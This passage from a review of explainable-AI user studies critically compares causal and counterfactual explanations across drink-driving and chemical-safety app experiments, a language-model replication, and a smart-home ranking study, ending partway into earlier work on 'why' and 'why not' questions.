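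The groups' ratings differed much more. The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group (p = .002, d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (p < .001, d = 0.88). On each of the eight trust questions, the counterfactual group gave the highest average rating and the causal group the lowest.

However, neither group differed significantly from the control group on satisfaction or trust. The experiment shows that people rated counterfactual explanations above causal ones, but not that they valued either above a plain statement of the outcome. The causal group's low ratings are at least as striking as the counterfactual group's high ones. The causal group's average satisfaction was below 24, the score for answering "neutral" throughout, while the control group's was above 24.

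Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentences may have disappointed people because they added no information. Sarah's 4 units already appeared in the table above the explanation, so participants learned from the sentence only which row to look at. The instructions may have added to the disappointment. Participants in the causal group read that they would get an explanation of the details "that led to the decision", but the explanation covered only one detail out of five. The control group wasn't told to expect this but still had to say whether "the explanation of how the app works" was satisfying, and it isn't clear what they had in mind.

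### Categories and numbers

The experiment also compared categorical and continuous features. Gender and stomach fullness are categorical because each takes one of a few separate values (here two). Warren and colleagues treat units, weight and drinking time as continuous. They expected categorical features to be easier because people who imagine how an accident could have turned out differently rarely change quantities such as time or speed.

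Accuracy improved from training to testing in the cases about gender (d = 0.50) and stomach fullness (d = 0.39), but not in those about amount of alcohol, weight or drinking time. In the test phase, people did better on gender than on any other feature, and better on stomach fullness than on weight or drinking time. During training, only gender stood out. The number of values a feature has seems to matter more than whether it is labelled "continuous". The cases contained 60 different drinking times and 36 weights but only 4 amounts of alcohol, and people did better on amount of alcohol than on drinking time or weight.

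The way the researchers chose the cases may also explain this result. They kept a gender case only if switching the gender flipped the decision. Other things being equal, the formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than men, so every woman in those cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. Likewise, in the stomach cases, everyone with an empty stomach must have been over the limit. In the test phase, the screen also told participants which feature to consider, presumably the one the researchers had used to select the case. Anyone who answered "over" for women and "under" for men would then have got every gender case right. This shortcut doesn't work for weight, because how heavy someone must be to stay under the limit depends on their other features.

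This would explain why accuracy rose in the test phase, when the screen began to display the feature's name, and why it rose regardless of which explanation people had read. It would also mean the result depends partly on these particular cases. An app that uses gender among many other features, and doesn't show when gender is decisive, might be no easier to predict.

Woodward's account of explanation suggests that a counterfactual should have its clearest advantage when it gives a number that the causal sentence lacks, as in "3 units instead of 4" but not "if Sarah had been a man". But counterfactual explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more for some features than for others (p = .335). The questionnaires were about the app as a whole, so they can't show whether people liked counterfactuals more when they contained a number.

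Two later experiments had 136 and 211 participants. According to the doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), the three experiments show that counterfactual explanations improve understanding, that users prefer them to causal explanations, and that they "slightly improve upon" causal explanations. The thesis also reports that people understood explanations about categorical features more easily. Warren, Byrne and Keane presented the research at a conference in 2023 as *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*, and an extended journal version with the same title appeared in 2024.

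Programs that generate counterfactuals could use this result, but Warren, Smyth and Keane note in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* that counterfactuals that differ only in categories are rare in real datasets. They therefore convert numbers into categories. A bank could then tell a customer to raise her credit score "from bad to good" instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. This may be easier to understand, but she no longer learns how much her score must rise. Counterfactuals can also give a range instead of a single value, and Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*.

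### Was the wording the only difference?

The two SafeLimit sentences about Sarah differ in information as well as wording. The counterfactual includes a second number, 3 units, and shows what the app would decide about someone with that number and Sarah's other details, so it is in effect another solved example. Over 40 training cases, the counterfactual group learned the app's decision for 80 people, 40 described in the tables and 40 imaginary, while the causal group learned it only for the 40 in the tables.

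People may have liked the counterfactual explanations because they contained more information, regardless of their grammar. The extra information also makes the accuracy result more surprising, since twice as many solved examples led to only about two more correct answers out of 80. Perhaps participants paid little attention to the extra examples, or couldn't combine them into a rule with five inputs.

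A fairer comparison would give both groups the same information. One way is to add the missing figure to the causal sentence: "Sarah is over the limit because she drank 4 units, and the limit for someone like her is 3." Another is to remove the figure from the counterfactual. Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, took the second approach in four experiments run with Byrne. When Zoe was under the limit, the counterfactual group read that she would have been over it if she had drunk more units of alcohol. The causal group read that she was under it because she drank few units.

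Neither sentence gives a threshold, and both show that more alcohol means a higher risk of being over the limit. They differ slightly because "more" compares Zoe with an imagined version of herself, while "few" implies a general standard for drinking. The explanations about stomach fullness don't have even that difference. "Under the limit because he drank on a full stomach" and "would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach" cite the same feature, and anyone who knows that a stomach in this app is either full or empty can work out the alternative.

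Celar also had participants rate each explanation as they read it, using a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that it "was helpful". The earlier SafeLimit study instead used an overall questionnaire at the end, which mixes people's opinions of the explanations with everything else they remember about the app.

### The same cases with unfamiliar names

To test the effect of familiarity, Celar gave half the participants SafeLimit and the other half ChemSafe, which used the same cases, numbers and logic but renamed the features. Weight became an occupational exposure limit, units of alcohol became pH, and drinking time became exposure duration. Gender became an air pollution rating, and stomach fullness became a rating based on the PNEC, the concentration below which a substance should do no harm to the environment. People who knew nothing about either subject would therefore have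 found the two apps equally hard.

In the first experiment, 177 people read and rated 16 explanations, then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases. All the cases were close to the limit, with blood alcohol levels between 0.06% and 0.09%, so common sense alone wasn't much help.

With the alternative figure removed, people still rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (p < .001). The reported F statistic of 22.04 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.7, similar to the difference in satisfaction in the earlier study. The extra number in sentences like "3 units instead of 4" therefore can't be the whole reason people liked counterfactuals. This is the best evidence in either set of experiments that the form of the explanation matters in itself.

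Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = .71). Participants got 66% of predictions right with SafeLimit and 56% with ChemSafe, where guessing would give 50%. The two apps followed the same rules, so participants probably did better with SafeLimit because of what they already knew about alcohol. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped people predict.

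Familiarity raised the helpfulness ratings of both kinds of explanation but did not affect the gap between them (p = .75), which was about the same for drinks as for chemicals with an unfamiliar rating. This counts against the prediction from Byrne's theory that people should favour counterfactuals less when they find the counterfactual situation hard to picture. Perhaps people can picture "a longer exposure" well enough without knowing anything about the chemical. Or perhaps they like counterfactuals for some other reason, such as the impression that the system has considered an alternative.

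Warren and colleagues worry that counterfactuals may create an illusion of understanding. If that had happened here, people who read counterfactuals should have been more confident in their predictions, but when they were asked about each prediction, they weren't (p = .34). They found the explanations more helpful but didn't seem to think they had become better at predicting what the app would do. They may still have had an illusion of understanding the app in general, since the confidence question concerned one case at a time.

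### Deciding for oneself

People who use such an app normally want to know what to do themselves, not to predict its decision about a stranger. In the second experiment, 173 new participants read and rated the same explanations, but then imagined that each new set of details described their own situation. They chose whether they would be prepared to drive or, with ChemSafe, to handle the chemical. Celar counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app's. The analysis left out 49 people with strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink, because they might have given the same answer every time.

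This time the counterfactual group made more accurate decisions than the causal group (p ≈ .03). The preference for counterfactuals was weaker than in the prediction experiment and just missed significance (p = .068), even though the first halves of the two experiments were identical.

Counterfactual explanations led to clearly better decisions in eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations in six, with little difference in the other two. Which group did better depended mostly on whether the details were safe. When they were safe, so that the right decision was to go ahead, the counterfactual group was more accurate by about 15 percentage points (the midpoint of the reported confidence interval). When they were unsafe, the causal group was more accurate by about 8 points. Averaged over all 16 cases, the counterfactual group was more accurate by about 3.5 points, or roughly half a case per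 person.

Celar and Byrne think an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when things went well ("he would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation does it when they went badly ("he was over the limit because..."). On this view, mentioning a bad outcome gives a useful warning even if that outcome didn't happen.

Most of the pattern could also come from a greater readiness to say yes, with only a small improvement in telling safe cases from unsafe ones. In an unsafe case, a less accurate decision is a decision to drive or to handle the chemical. So people who had read counterfactuals were more willing to go ahead in both kinds of case, by about 15 points when it was safe and about 8 points when it was not. This interpretation has the advantage of not requiring people to connect each new case with a particular type of explanation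 from the first half, but it doesn't explain why counterfactuals should make people bolder. One possibility is that half of them describe how someone over the limit could have been under it, which may make safety seem easier to achieve.

The designer of an app about drinking and driving would choose counterfactual explanations if they looked only at overall accuracy, but might choose causal ones if they thought one wrong decision to drive was worse than several unnecessary taxi rides.

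Five experiments by Dai on risky decisions also suggest that counterfactuals can move people towards an option they would normally avoid. In these problems, the option most people choose depends on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses. Participants were reluctant to switch to the less usual option when an AI system proposed it, more so than when a human expert did. They switched when given a counterfactual explanation, which Dai takes as a sign that the explanation led them to consider alternatives. But an explanation that persuades people to follow good advice may also persuade them to follow bad advice, so agreeing with an AI system isn't the same as understanding it.

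### When the app is wrong

The last two experiments reversed every decision the app made, so if the formula put someone under the limit, the app said they were over it. The explanations were reversed to match, so a participant might read that a person was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. 184 people predicted the app's decisions in one experiment, and 186 people made their own decisions in the other.

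| Task | App's decisions | People | Counterfactual rated more helpful than causal? | Agreement with the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the app | Correct | 177 | Yes (p < .001) | No significant difference (p = .71) |
| Decide for oneself | Correct | 173 | Not significantly (p = .068) | Higher after counterfactuals (p ≈ .03) |
| Predict the app | Wrong | 184 | No (p = .89) | No significant difference (p = .69) |
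| Decide for oneself | Wrong | 186 | No significant difference (p = .06) | No significant difference (p = .36) |

The preference for counterfactual explanations was therefore significant in only one of the four experiments. (The groups add up to 720 people, although Celar gives the total as 731.) The two results just above the .05 threshold are weak evidence of a difference and don't prove that there was none. But the results are less consistent than a reader would expect after being told only that people find counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations.

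Errors had a much larger effect than wording. SafeLimit users found the reversed explanations far less helpful than ChemSafe users did, presumably because they could tell that something was wrong. After seeing 16 examples of the app's decisions, SafeLimit users predicted further decisions correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have answered from their own knowledge of alcohol rather than from the examples, perhaps because they assumed the app was meant to be right. They were also more confident than the ChemSafe users, whose predictions matched the app more often.

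This shows a limit of using prediction to measure understanding. A person who understands that an app is unreliable may still score badly, because she uses her own knowledge of the subject to answer with what the app should decide.

It is harder to say why the preference for counterfactuals disappeared. If false explanations are unhelpful in any form, that could explain the result for SafeLimit, where people could spot the errors. This is harder to apply to ChemSafe, which is fictional, so its reversed rules are no more false than the original ones. If its users couldn't tell that the app was "wrong", they should have preferred counterfactuals, as they did in the first experiment. The prediction task showed no sign of this, as the gap between the two forms was no larger for chemicals than for alcohol (p = .81).

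ChemSafe users may have known more about the subject than the design allowed for. Most people would guess that longer exposure to a chemical is more dangerous, and the reversed app implied the opposite. Users' agreement with the app was also slightly lower when its rules were reversed (52% to 53%, compared with 56% to 57%), although those figures come from different experiments with different people. Alternatively, the preference may be less stable than the first experiment suggested. Repeating that experiment with more participants, and with invented features that nobody could have opinions about, would help to decide between these explanations.

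Real systems are rarely wrong every time. Celar's experiments don't show what happens when an app makes one mistake in 20 decisions, or when it makes a correct decision but explains it poorly.

### Language models as participants

Developers rarely run experiments like these, partly because they take time and money. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) tested whether large language models could replace the human participants. They gave seven models the materials from the first of the four experiments, in which people rated explanations and then predicted the decisions of a correct app. The models included GPT-4o Mini and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral.

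Each model rated the 16 explanations, made the 16 predictions and stated its confidence. In some runs it had its earlier answers available, as a person would remember them, and in others it answered each question separately. To imitate a group of people, the researchers presented the cases in different orders and treated each order as a different participant. They ran the same statistical tests as in the human study.

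Those tests have nine results, three for each measure (helpfulness, accuracy and confidence): whether the kind of explanation made a difference, whether familiarity did, and whether one changed the effect of the other. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, matched the human results on six of the nine. The models did best on the tests of prediction accuracy and worst on those of confidence. The smaller version of Llama 3 matched the human results better than the larger one. Averaging several runs for each simulated participant usually improved the match.

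Matching six of the nine human results is less impressive than it sounds, because only four of the nine effects were significant in the human experiment: explanation type affected helpfulness, and familiarity affected all three measures. A participant pool that answered at random would usually show no significant differences, so it would match people on about five of the nine if significance were the only criterion. Success on prediction accuracy is especially easy to overrate, since two of the three human results for that measure were null.

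Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared averages as well as statistical significance. They caution that they reproduced only one study, that some models' answers did not fully meet the assumptions of the statistical tests, and that the original experiment may have been in the models' training data. They suggest using language models for early checks, such as refining a design before asking busy doctors to take part.

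Language models have improved much since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models would do. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the published results, which makes the old experiments less useful as a test. In a stricter test, researchers would have models predict the outcome of an experiment nobody has run yet, such as the comparison in which the causal sentence also gives Sarah's limit, and then run it with people.

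## A ranking study in smart homes and offices

In the SafeLimit experiments, researchers picked one feature of a case and put it after "because" for one group and after "if" for another. A working system also has to select which facts to mention, and it may select different ones for causal and counterfactual explanations. Trapp built such a system for smart homes and offices in a master's thesis at the University of Cologne (2024), then asked 17 people to rank its counterfactual explanations against causal ones. A shorter conference paper on this work followed in 2025. Participants preferred the causal explanation in two of the six scenes and the counterfactual in four. Much of this pattern seems to come from which facts the explanations mentioned rather than from their form.

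### How the system builds a counterfactual

Many smart homes run on rules. A rule has one or more conditions and an action, such as "if the room is empty, turn off the lamp". When the conditions of several rules are true but their actions differ, the rule with the highest priority takes effect. The system can then easily produce a causal explanation by listing that rule's conditions ("the lamp is on because the sun has set"). If no rule ran, the system reports only that.

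For a counterfactual, the system first needs the foil, the state the user expected. People in the researchers' test lab ask for an explanation by scanning a tag on a device or filling in a form, which identifies the device but not what they expected it to do. An add-on by Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, therefore works out a likely foil. The system then takes four steps:

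1. It finds the rules that block the foil, meaning those with true conditions that hold the device in its present state.
2. It lists changes that would get past them. A change can stop a blocking rule by making one of its conditions false, or overrule it by meeting every condition of a higher-priority rule that produces the foil.
3. It drops changes the user can't make, unless there are no others.
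4. It ranks the remaining candidates and puts the best one into an "if" sentence.

If the system considered stopping or overruling each blocking rule separately, n rules would give 2ⁿ combinations. It avoids most of these because a rule that outranks one blocking rule also outranks all the blocking rules below it. Five blocking rules therefore give 6 candidates instead of 32.

Trapp distinguishes three degrees of control for the third step. Users can change some things directly, such as a heater's temperature. They can change others only through a rule. For example, staff can't open a lab door themselves, but it opens when the manager is on the same floor. Users can't change things like the weather at all.

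The conference paper illustrates the procedure with a lamp that is on in the evening when the user expected it to be off. Four rules control the lamp. The paper's list of possible changes makes sense only if 1 is the highest priority:

| Priority | Rule | True now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | If it is sunny, turn the lamp off | No |
| 2 | If the sun has set, turn the lamp on | Yes |
| 3 | If the room is empty, turn the lamp off | No |
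| 4 | If it is after 5 p.m., turn the lamp on | Yes |

The rules with priorities 2 and 4 block the foil. There are three main ways past them:

- If it were sunny, rule 1 would outrank both.
- If the sun had not set and the room were empty, rule 2 would no longer apply and rule 3 would outrank rule 4.
- If the sun had not set and it were before 5 p.m., neither blocking rule would apply.

The user can't change the weather, the sunset or the time, so the system selects the empty room as the condition and produces the sentence "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty."

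By the rules in the example, this sentence is false. If the user left the room after sunset, rule 2 would still outrank rule 3 and the lamp would stay on. Reversing the priorities doesn't help. The empty-room rule has priority 3, between the two blocking rules, so the 5 p.m. rule would then outrank it. The mistake may be only in the printed example, not in the software. But it shows a risk of leaving out changes the user can't make. Every true counterfactual here includes such a change, and without it the advice doesn't work.

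### Ranking the candidates

The system scores the remaining candidates on four criteria. It favours candidates with few changes and few knock-on effects on other devices, and changes that restore a state the device was in recently. It also favours changes that make the situation more normal, since people who imagine alternatives tend to undo whatever was unusual. It combines the four with a standard method called TOPSIS:

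C = S⁻ / (S* + S⁻)

Here S* is a candidate's distance from an imaginary ideal that has the best score on every criterion, and S⁻ is its distance from an imaginary worst case. A perfect candidate has C = 1. (The thesis tells the reader to choose the lowest C, which must be a slip, since it also describes the winner as the candidate closest to the ideal.)

Here is an example with invented figures and only two of the criteria. Opening a door takes one change, and the door was last open four hours ago. Opening a window and starting a fan takes two changes, but the window was last open and the fan last on an hour ago. TOPSIS divides each figure by the square root of the sum of squares for its criterion. The candidates then differ by 0.45 in number of changes and by 0.73 in recency. The door gets C = 0.45 / (0.73 + 0.45) = 0.38, and the window and fan get 0.73 / (0.45 + 0.73) = 0.62. The system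 would therefore recommend the window and fan, so its "minimal change" isn't always the option with the fewest changes.

Users can adjust the weights, but Trapp did not test whether people would choose the counterfactual ranked first. Standard measures often fail to match people's choices. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a model based on users' own preferences. The model predicted which counterfactual they preferred 84% of the time and matched their choices 34% better than measures such as closeness.

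### Six confusing scenes

The 17 participants were personal contacts, each interviewed for about 15 minutes. They looked at slides with pictures, animations and sounds and imagined themselves in each scene. In scenes 1 to 4, it was their first day in a new office, and they had to give a presentation at 9 a.m. In scenes 5 and 6, they were at home, looking after the room of a flatmate on holiday. After something unexpected happened, they said whether they wanted an explanation. They then received three slips of paper, one with a causal explanation, one with a counterfactual explanation and one with the words "no explanation", and ranked them.

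Everyone saw the scenes in the same order. The table shortens the two explanations to the part after "because" or "if":

| Scene | Because... | If... | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Music starts when you enter the social room for coffee | no meeting is going on and the room is not empty | there was a meeting going on | Causal, clearly |
| 2. The meeting room door is locked | it is before 8:30 am | it was not before 8:30 am | Causal, overwhelmingly |
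| 3. You turn the lights up to 100%, but they go to 70% | only one person is in the room | a device was connected to the projector | Counterfactual, clearly |
| 4. The music does not start in the social room | no rule was executed | there was no meeting going on | Counterfactual, clearly |
| 5. The air conditioning is on in your flatmate's empty room | it is sunny and all windows are closed | the door was open for over 10 minutes and not all windows were closed | Counterfactual, with divided opinions |
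| 6. The blinds stop halfway down | you pressed the button twice and the plant lights are off | the plant lights were not off | Counterfactual, narrowly |

The slides told participants what outcome to expect, so the foil was never in doubt. Trapp left the foil-guessing add-on out of the study and reports using only devices with two states, whose foil is the other state. The lights in scene 3 and the blinds in scene 6 have more than two states, but participants knew what they were supposed to want there too. The study therefore doesn't show how people react when the system guesses the wrong foil.

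### The facts in the two sentences

The two explanations had the same content only in scene 2, where all but two people ranked the causal one first. If people had chosen at random, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tries. This result is the opposite of that in the first ChemSafe and SafeLimit experiment, where people found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations with the same content.

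One reason may be that the causal sentence in scene 2 already includes the threshold, unlike the bank's "because your income was £30,000". Someone who reads "because it is before 8:30 am" knows when to come back. The counterfactual was also clumsy. Trapp points out that "not before 8:30 am" could have been written as "after 8:30 am". So participants may have rejected the awkward wording rather than counterfactuals in general.

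In scene 3, the causal explanation cited the rule that dimmed the lights when only one person was in the room. The counterfactual cited a different rule, which turned the lights up fully when someone connected a device to the projector. A person about to give a presentation could do that immediately. Most participants ranked the counterfactual first, including all nine who had said beforehand that they cared more about solutions than reasons. The causal explanation would have been just as useful if it had added that connecting a laptop turns the lights up.

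The alternatives to the counterfactual were even weaker in scene 4. "The speaker remains off because no rule was executed" gives users almost no information, and participants ranked it slightly below no explanation. They may have preferred the counterfactual simply because it was the only slip that mentioned the meeting.

The counterfactual was at a disadvantage in scene 1 because someone fetching coffee has little use for knowing that the speaker would have stayed off if there had been a meeting. Most participants didn't want an explanation in that scene, and they most often ranked the counterfactual last. The counterfactual also left out one of the rule's two conditions, that the room was not empty. Some participants noticed omissions like this when they compared the explanations, and thought the counterfactuals were wrong or incomplete.

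All 17 people wanted an explanation in scene 5, but they disagreed about the counterfactual, ranking it both first and last more often than the causal explanation. Its advice was to open both the door and a window, but opening the door was probably unnecessary. Opening a window alone would have made a condition of the air-conditioning rule false, and under the system's assumption in scene 1, a device returns to its earlier state when that happens. The causal explanation also mentioned the closed windows, so an attentive reader could have worked out the simpler solution from it.

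Both sentences in scene 6 mentioned the plant lights, and participants preferred the counterfactual only by a narrow margin. The margin was narrow even though they had just read that they had followed the counterfactual from scene 5 and turned off the air conditioning, which may have made this kind of advice look reliable.

The counterfactual won most clearly when it contained something useful that the causal sentence lacked, so the number of scenes each form won is a poor measure of which form people like. Across all 102 rankings, the causal explanation came first slightly more often than the counterfactual, even though it won fewer scenes, because it won its two scenes by large margins. It also came last slightly more often, mostly because of scene 4.

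### Language and content

After the last scene, the interviewer explained the difference between the two types and gave participants lists of all the explanations they had seen. Participants then rated whether they liked each type "linguistically" and "content-wise", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Causal | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language, average (standard deviation) | 4.24 (0.75) | 2.94 (1.03) |
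| Content, average (standard deviation) | 3.53 (1.18) | 3.65 (1.00) |

Trapp ran no statistical tests because the sample was small. But the published averages and standard deviations imply that the difference in language ratings is statistically significant (p < .01), whatever the correlation between participants' two ratings.

The 17 participants' content ratings added up to 62 points for the counterfactuals and 60 for the causal explanations, a difference so small that one person changing a 3 to a 5 could have produced it. The conference paper nevertheless concludes that people often find the information in counterfactuals more valuable. It also describes the two ratings as measures of clarity and usefulness, although participants had only rated how much they liked the language and the content.

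Trapp suggests that a language model could improve the wording. Three of the six counterfactuals contained phrases such as "not all windows were closed", which could have been "a window was open". The effect of rewording would be easy to test, and scene 2 would be the best place to start. If people still preferred the causal explanation when the counterfactual was "the door would be open if it was after 8:30", the clumsy negation could not be the reason.

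Preferences also differed between participants. Trapp counted how often each person ranked each type of explanation first, and found that five people favoured causal explanations, four favoured counterfactual ones and eight had no clear preference. Five people ranked the same type first in at least five of the six scenes. So a few people seem to prefer one type in almost any situation, while about half switch between them.

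### How Trapp scored the influences

To find out what made people switch, Trapp listed circumstances that might matter and gave each a score. For counterfactuals, a scene adds 1 to the score if the circumstance was present and the counterfactual won, or if it was absent and the counterfactual lost. Otherwise it subtracts 1. The total can range from −6 to +6.

| Circumstance | Scenes | Score for counterfactuals |
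| --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | 1, 2, 3 | −4 |
| At home rather than in the office | 5, 6 | +2 |
| Wish to change the situation | 2, 3, 5, 6 | +2 |
| Most people wanted an explanation | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | +4 |
| Actionable counterfactual | 3, 5, 6 | +4 |

A score of 4 out of 6 is easy to get by chance. Given which explanation won each scene, eight of the 20 ways to pick three scenes out of six produce a score of +4 or −4, and the other 12 produce 0. A label assigned to three scenes at random would therefore appear as important as time pressure or actionability 40% of the time. Trapp also chose the circumstances after the study, partly in response to participants' comments, and acknowledges that this risks confirmation bias.

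The scores also don't reflect how strongly participants preferred one form in each scene. Scene 2, where the preference was overwhelming, counts no more than scene 6, where the two forms were nearly tied.

### Time pressure and the order of the scenes

The conference paper reports that people prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and suggests that these take less effort to understand. But the scenes with time pressure were the first three, so the effect of time pressure can't be separated from the effect of order. Whether a scene was one of the first two predicts the winner perfectly, which none of the circumstances in the table does. Trapp thinks participants probably needed time to get used to the counterfactual sentences.

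Practice alone can't explain the preference for counterfactuals. If people simply liked counterfactuals more with familiarity, the preference should have been strongest at the end, but it was strong in scenes 3 and 4 and weak in scenes 5 and 6. The usefulness of the sentences fits this pattern better.

Scene 3 also counts against the claim about time pressure, because participants clearly preferred the counterfactual even though the presentation was closer than in scenes 1 and 2. A person in a hurry may want the explanation that solves the problem soonest, even if it takes slightly longer to read. In scene 1, participants preferred the causal explanation although it was five words longer than the counterfactual. Participants were also not really in a hurry, since they only imagined the presentation and could study the slips as long as they liked.

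Other research supports the idea that reading explanations takes time users may not want to spend. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, people took longer to choose a recommendation when it came with an explanation. Structured explanations delayed them about 40% to 60% as much as unstructured ones, depending on the version. Most people surveyed for *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) preferred short explanations, and the researchers suggest lack of time as a likely reason. Neither result favours "because" explanations over "if" explanations, since either kind can be short and clear.

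The comparison of home and office has the same weakness. Participants preferred the counterfactual in both home scenes, but these were also the last two scenes, involved no time pressure and offered changes people could make. One participant said they didn't care what happened in the office because it wasn't their own space. This is a plausible reason to make less effort there, but it is only one person's comment.

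Researchers could separate these influences by showing all participants the same locked door but giving only some of them a deadline, and by showing the scenes in random order. *V-SHiNE* (Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual smart home that would make this practical. Participants move through it in a web browser, operate devices and receive explanations, while the program records their ratings and actions. The team has tested it with 159 people, but that test compared context-aware explanations with fixed ones, not causal explanations with counterfactual ones.

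### Wanting to change something, and being able to

Roese's account of counterfactual thinking implies that counterfactuals should be more useful to people who want to change a situation. Without asking participants directly, Trapp judged that they wanted a change in scenes 2, 3, 5 and 6 but didn't care whether the speaker was on in scenes 1 and 4. Participants preferred the counterfactual in three of the four scenes where Trapp thought they wanted a change and in one of the other two, which is hardly a difference.

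The exception may mean that the wish for change matters only when the counterfactual is actionable. People presumably wanted the locked door to open as much as they wanted brighter lights, and both scenes took place in the office under time pressure. But they could connect a device to the projector, whereas they had no way to make it later than 8:30.

The thesis and the conference paper differ on which counterfactuals were actionable. The thesis lists those in scenes 3, 5 and 6 as actionable, but not the one in scene 2. The paper gives scene 2 as an example of an actionable counterfactual, and scene 5 as one where no actionable change was possible and the two explanations differed only in wording. The text of the explanations supports the thesis, since anyone in the room can open a door or a window. The paper's labels for the two scenes seem to be swapped. If those labels were right, the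 score for actionability would fall from +4 to 0.

Other studies give better evidence that people want changes they can make. *One counterfactual does not make an explanation* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose the more useful of two counterfactuals. One changed a direct cause of the outcome, and the other changed a less direct cause that the researchers considered easier to act on. For example, participants chose between "you would not have heartburn if you had less stomach acid" and "if you ate a banana". Other questions were about preventing a car accident and getting a loan. At the end, participants rated how easily they could change each thing, so the analysis could use their own view of what was actionable.

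The 49 people with usable questionnaires gave 637 answers and chose the more actionable counterfactual in 402 of them (63%), a moderate preference. The share was 67% for heartburn, 64% for car accidents and 57% for loans, the standard example in research on counterfactual explanations. The result for loans was not quite significant (p = .06). About three-quarters of the participants chose the actionable option more often than the other.

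Butz and colleagues expected participants to choose between a direct cause and an actionable one, but participants agreed with them about which option was more actionable in only 396 of the 637 answers. A system like Trapp's depends on labels that say which causes are actionable, and a designer who writes them in advance may misjudge what users can do. A label that is right in general can also be wrong for a particular person. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, give the example of a borrower who could get a loan by earning $10,000 more but can't take on extra shifts because she looks after children.

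Ratings of the counterfactuals in the *CounterEval* dataset also link feasibility to satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* reports that when two explanations had equal ratings on everything else, one extra point for feasibility went with about 0.36 more points for satisfaction on a six-point scale. Belief that the change would work was just as strongly linked to satisfaction. However, people who like an explanation may rate it highly on every quality, so these figures don't prove that feasibility causes satisfaction.

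Both studies compared counterfactuals only with each other, so they don't show that people prefer actionable counterfactuals to causal explanations. A causal explanation can also point to an action. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) varied what a listener wanted and what the listener could do across twelve conditions. Participants tended to choose explanations that pointed the listener to the best action. They were choosing explanations to give, not rating ones they received, but the result suggests that a system could make its causal explanations more useful by citing a condition the user can change.

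### Adding something or taking something away

Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. An additive one introduces something new ("if I had taken a tablet, I wouldn't have heartburn"), and a subtractive one removes something that happened ("if I hadn't eaten fried chicken, I wouldn't have heartburn"). Experiments that Trapp cites found that additive counterfactuals help people solve creative problems and subtractive ones help with analytical problems. According to Butz and colleagues, people come up with subtractive counterfactuals less often.

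Trapp adapts the distinction to rules. A counterfactual is additive if it would make a new rule take effect, and subtractive if it would stop a rule that is blocking the foil. The thesis scores subtractive counterfactuals +2 and additive ones 0, and recommends the subtractive kind where possible. The conference paper also reports a slight preference for subtractive counterfactuals.

By Trapp's definition, the result should be reversed. The counterfactual in scene 1 is subtractive because it would stop the rule that started the music, and the one in scene 4 is additive because it would make that rule take effect. The published scores can be reproduced only if these two labels are swapped. The swap may have happened because the sentence in scene 1 adds a meeting and the one in scene 4 removes one. With the labels corrected, additive counterfactuals score +4 and subtractive ones −2.

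This doesn't mean additive counterfactuals are better, because both purely additive ones appeared in scenes where the causal explanation was of little use, and two of the three purely subtractive ones appeared in the first two scenes. But designers have no reason to follow the recommendation in favour of subtractive counterfactuals.

### Do people know what they will prefer?

Before the first scene, 12 of the 17 participants said they preferred short explanations to detailed ones, and nine said solutions mattered more than reasons. If these answers predicted their rankings, a smart home could ask each new user two questions and choose a form of explanation to match. The conference paper reports a strong correlation between stated preferences and choices, based on how often each group ranked each explanation first.

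The thesis also counts how many people favoured each type of explanation, and by that count the connection largely disappears. Among the nine who wanted solutions, two favoured causal explanations, two favoured counterfactual ones and five had no clear preference. Among the eight who wanted reasons, the numbers were three, two and three. First-place totals hide this because each person contributes six first places, so one or two people with strong preferences can tilt a group's total.

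Wanting detail may have mattered more. Three of the five people who preferred longer explanations favoured the causal form, compared with two of the other 12. This makes sense, because the causal explanations listed every condition of a rule, while the counterfactuals often left some out. Still, chance alone would put at least three of the five people who favoured causal explanations in the group that preferred longer ones about 12% of the time.

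At the end of the study, some participants told Trapp that they had liked a different kind of explanation from the one they had named at the start. Asking people in a smart home which kind they want would probably be more informative after they have seen both for a while.

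## Earlier studies of the questions users ask

Long before Trapp asked people to rank causal and counterfactual explanations, researchers in human-computer interaction sorted explanations by the question they answer. A user may ask why a system did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if the situation changed, or how to get it to do what she wants. These categories only partly match the division into causal and counterfactual explanations, so older results about "why" and "why not" answers are weaker evidence about the two forms than they seem.

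### Four questions about a vacuum cleaner

A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner starts when nobody is at home and its battery is above 50%. It is still in its dock because someone is at home and the battery is at 30%.

| Question | Possible answer | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did it stay in its dock? | Because someone was at home. | Causal |
| Why did it not start? | Because someone was at home. | Causal |
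| Why did it not start? | It would have started if nobody had been at home and the battery had been above 50%. | Counterfactual |
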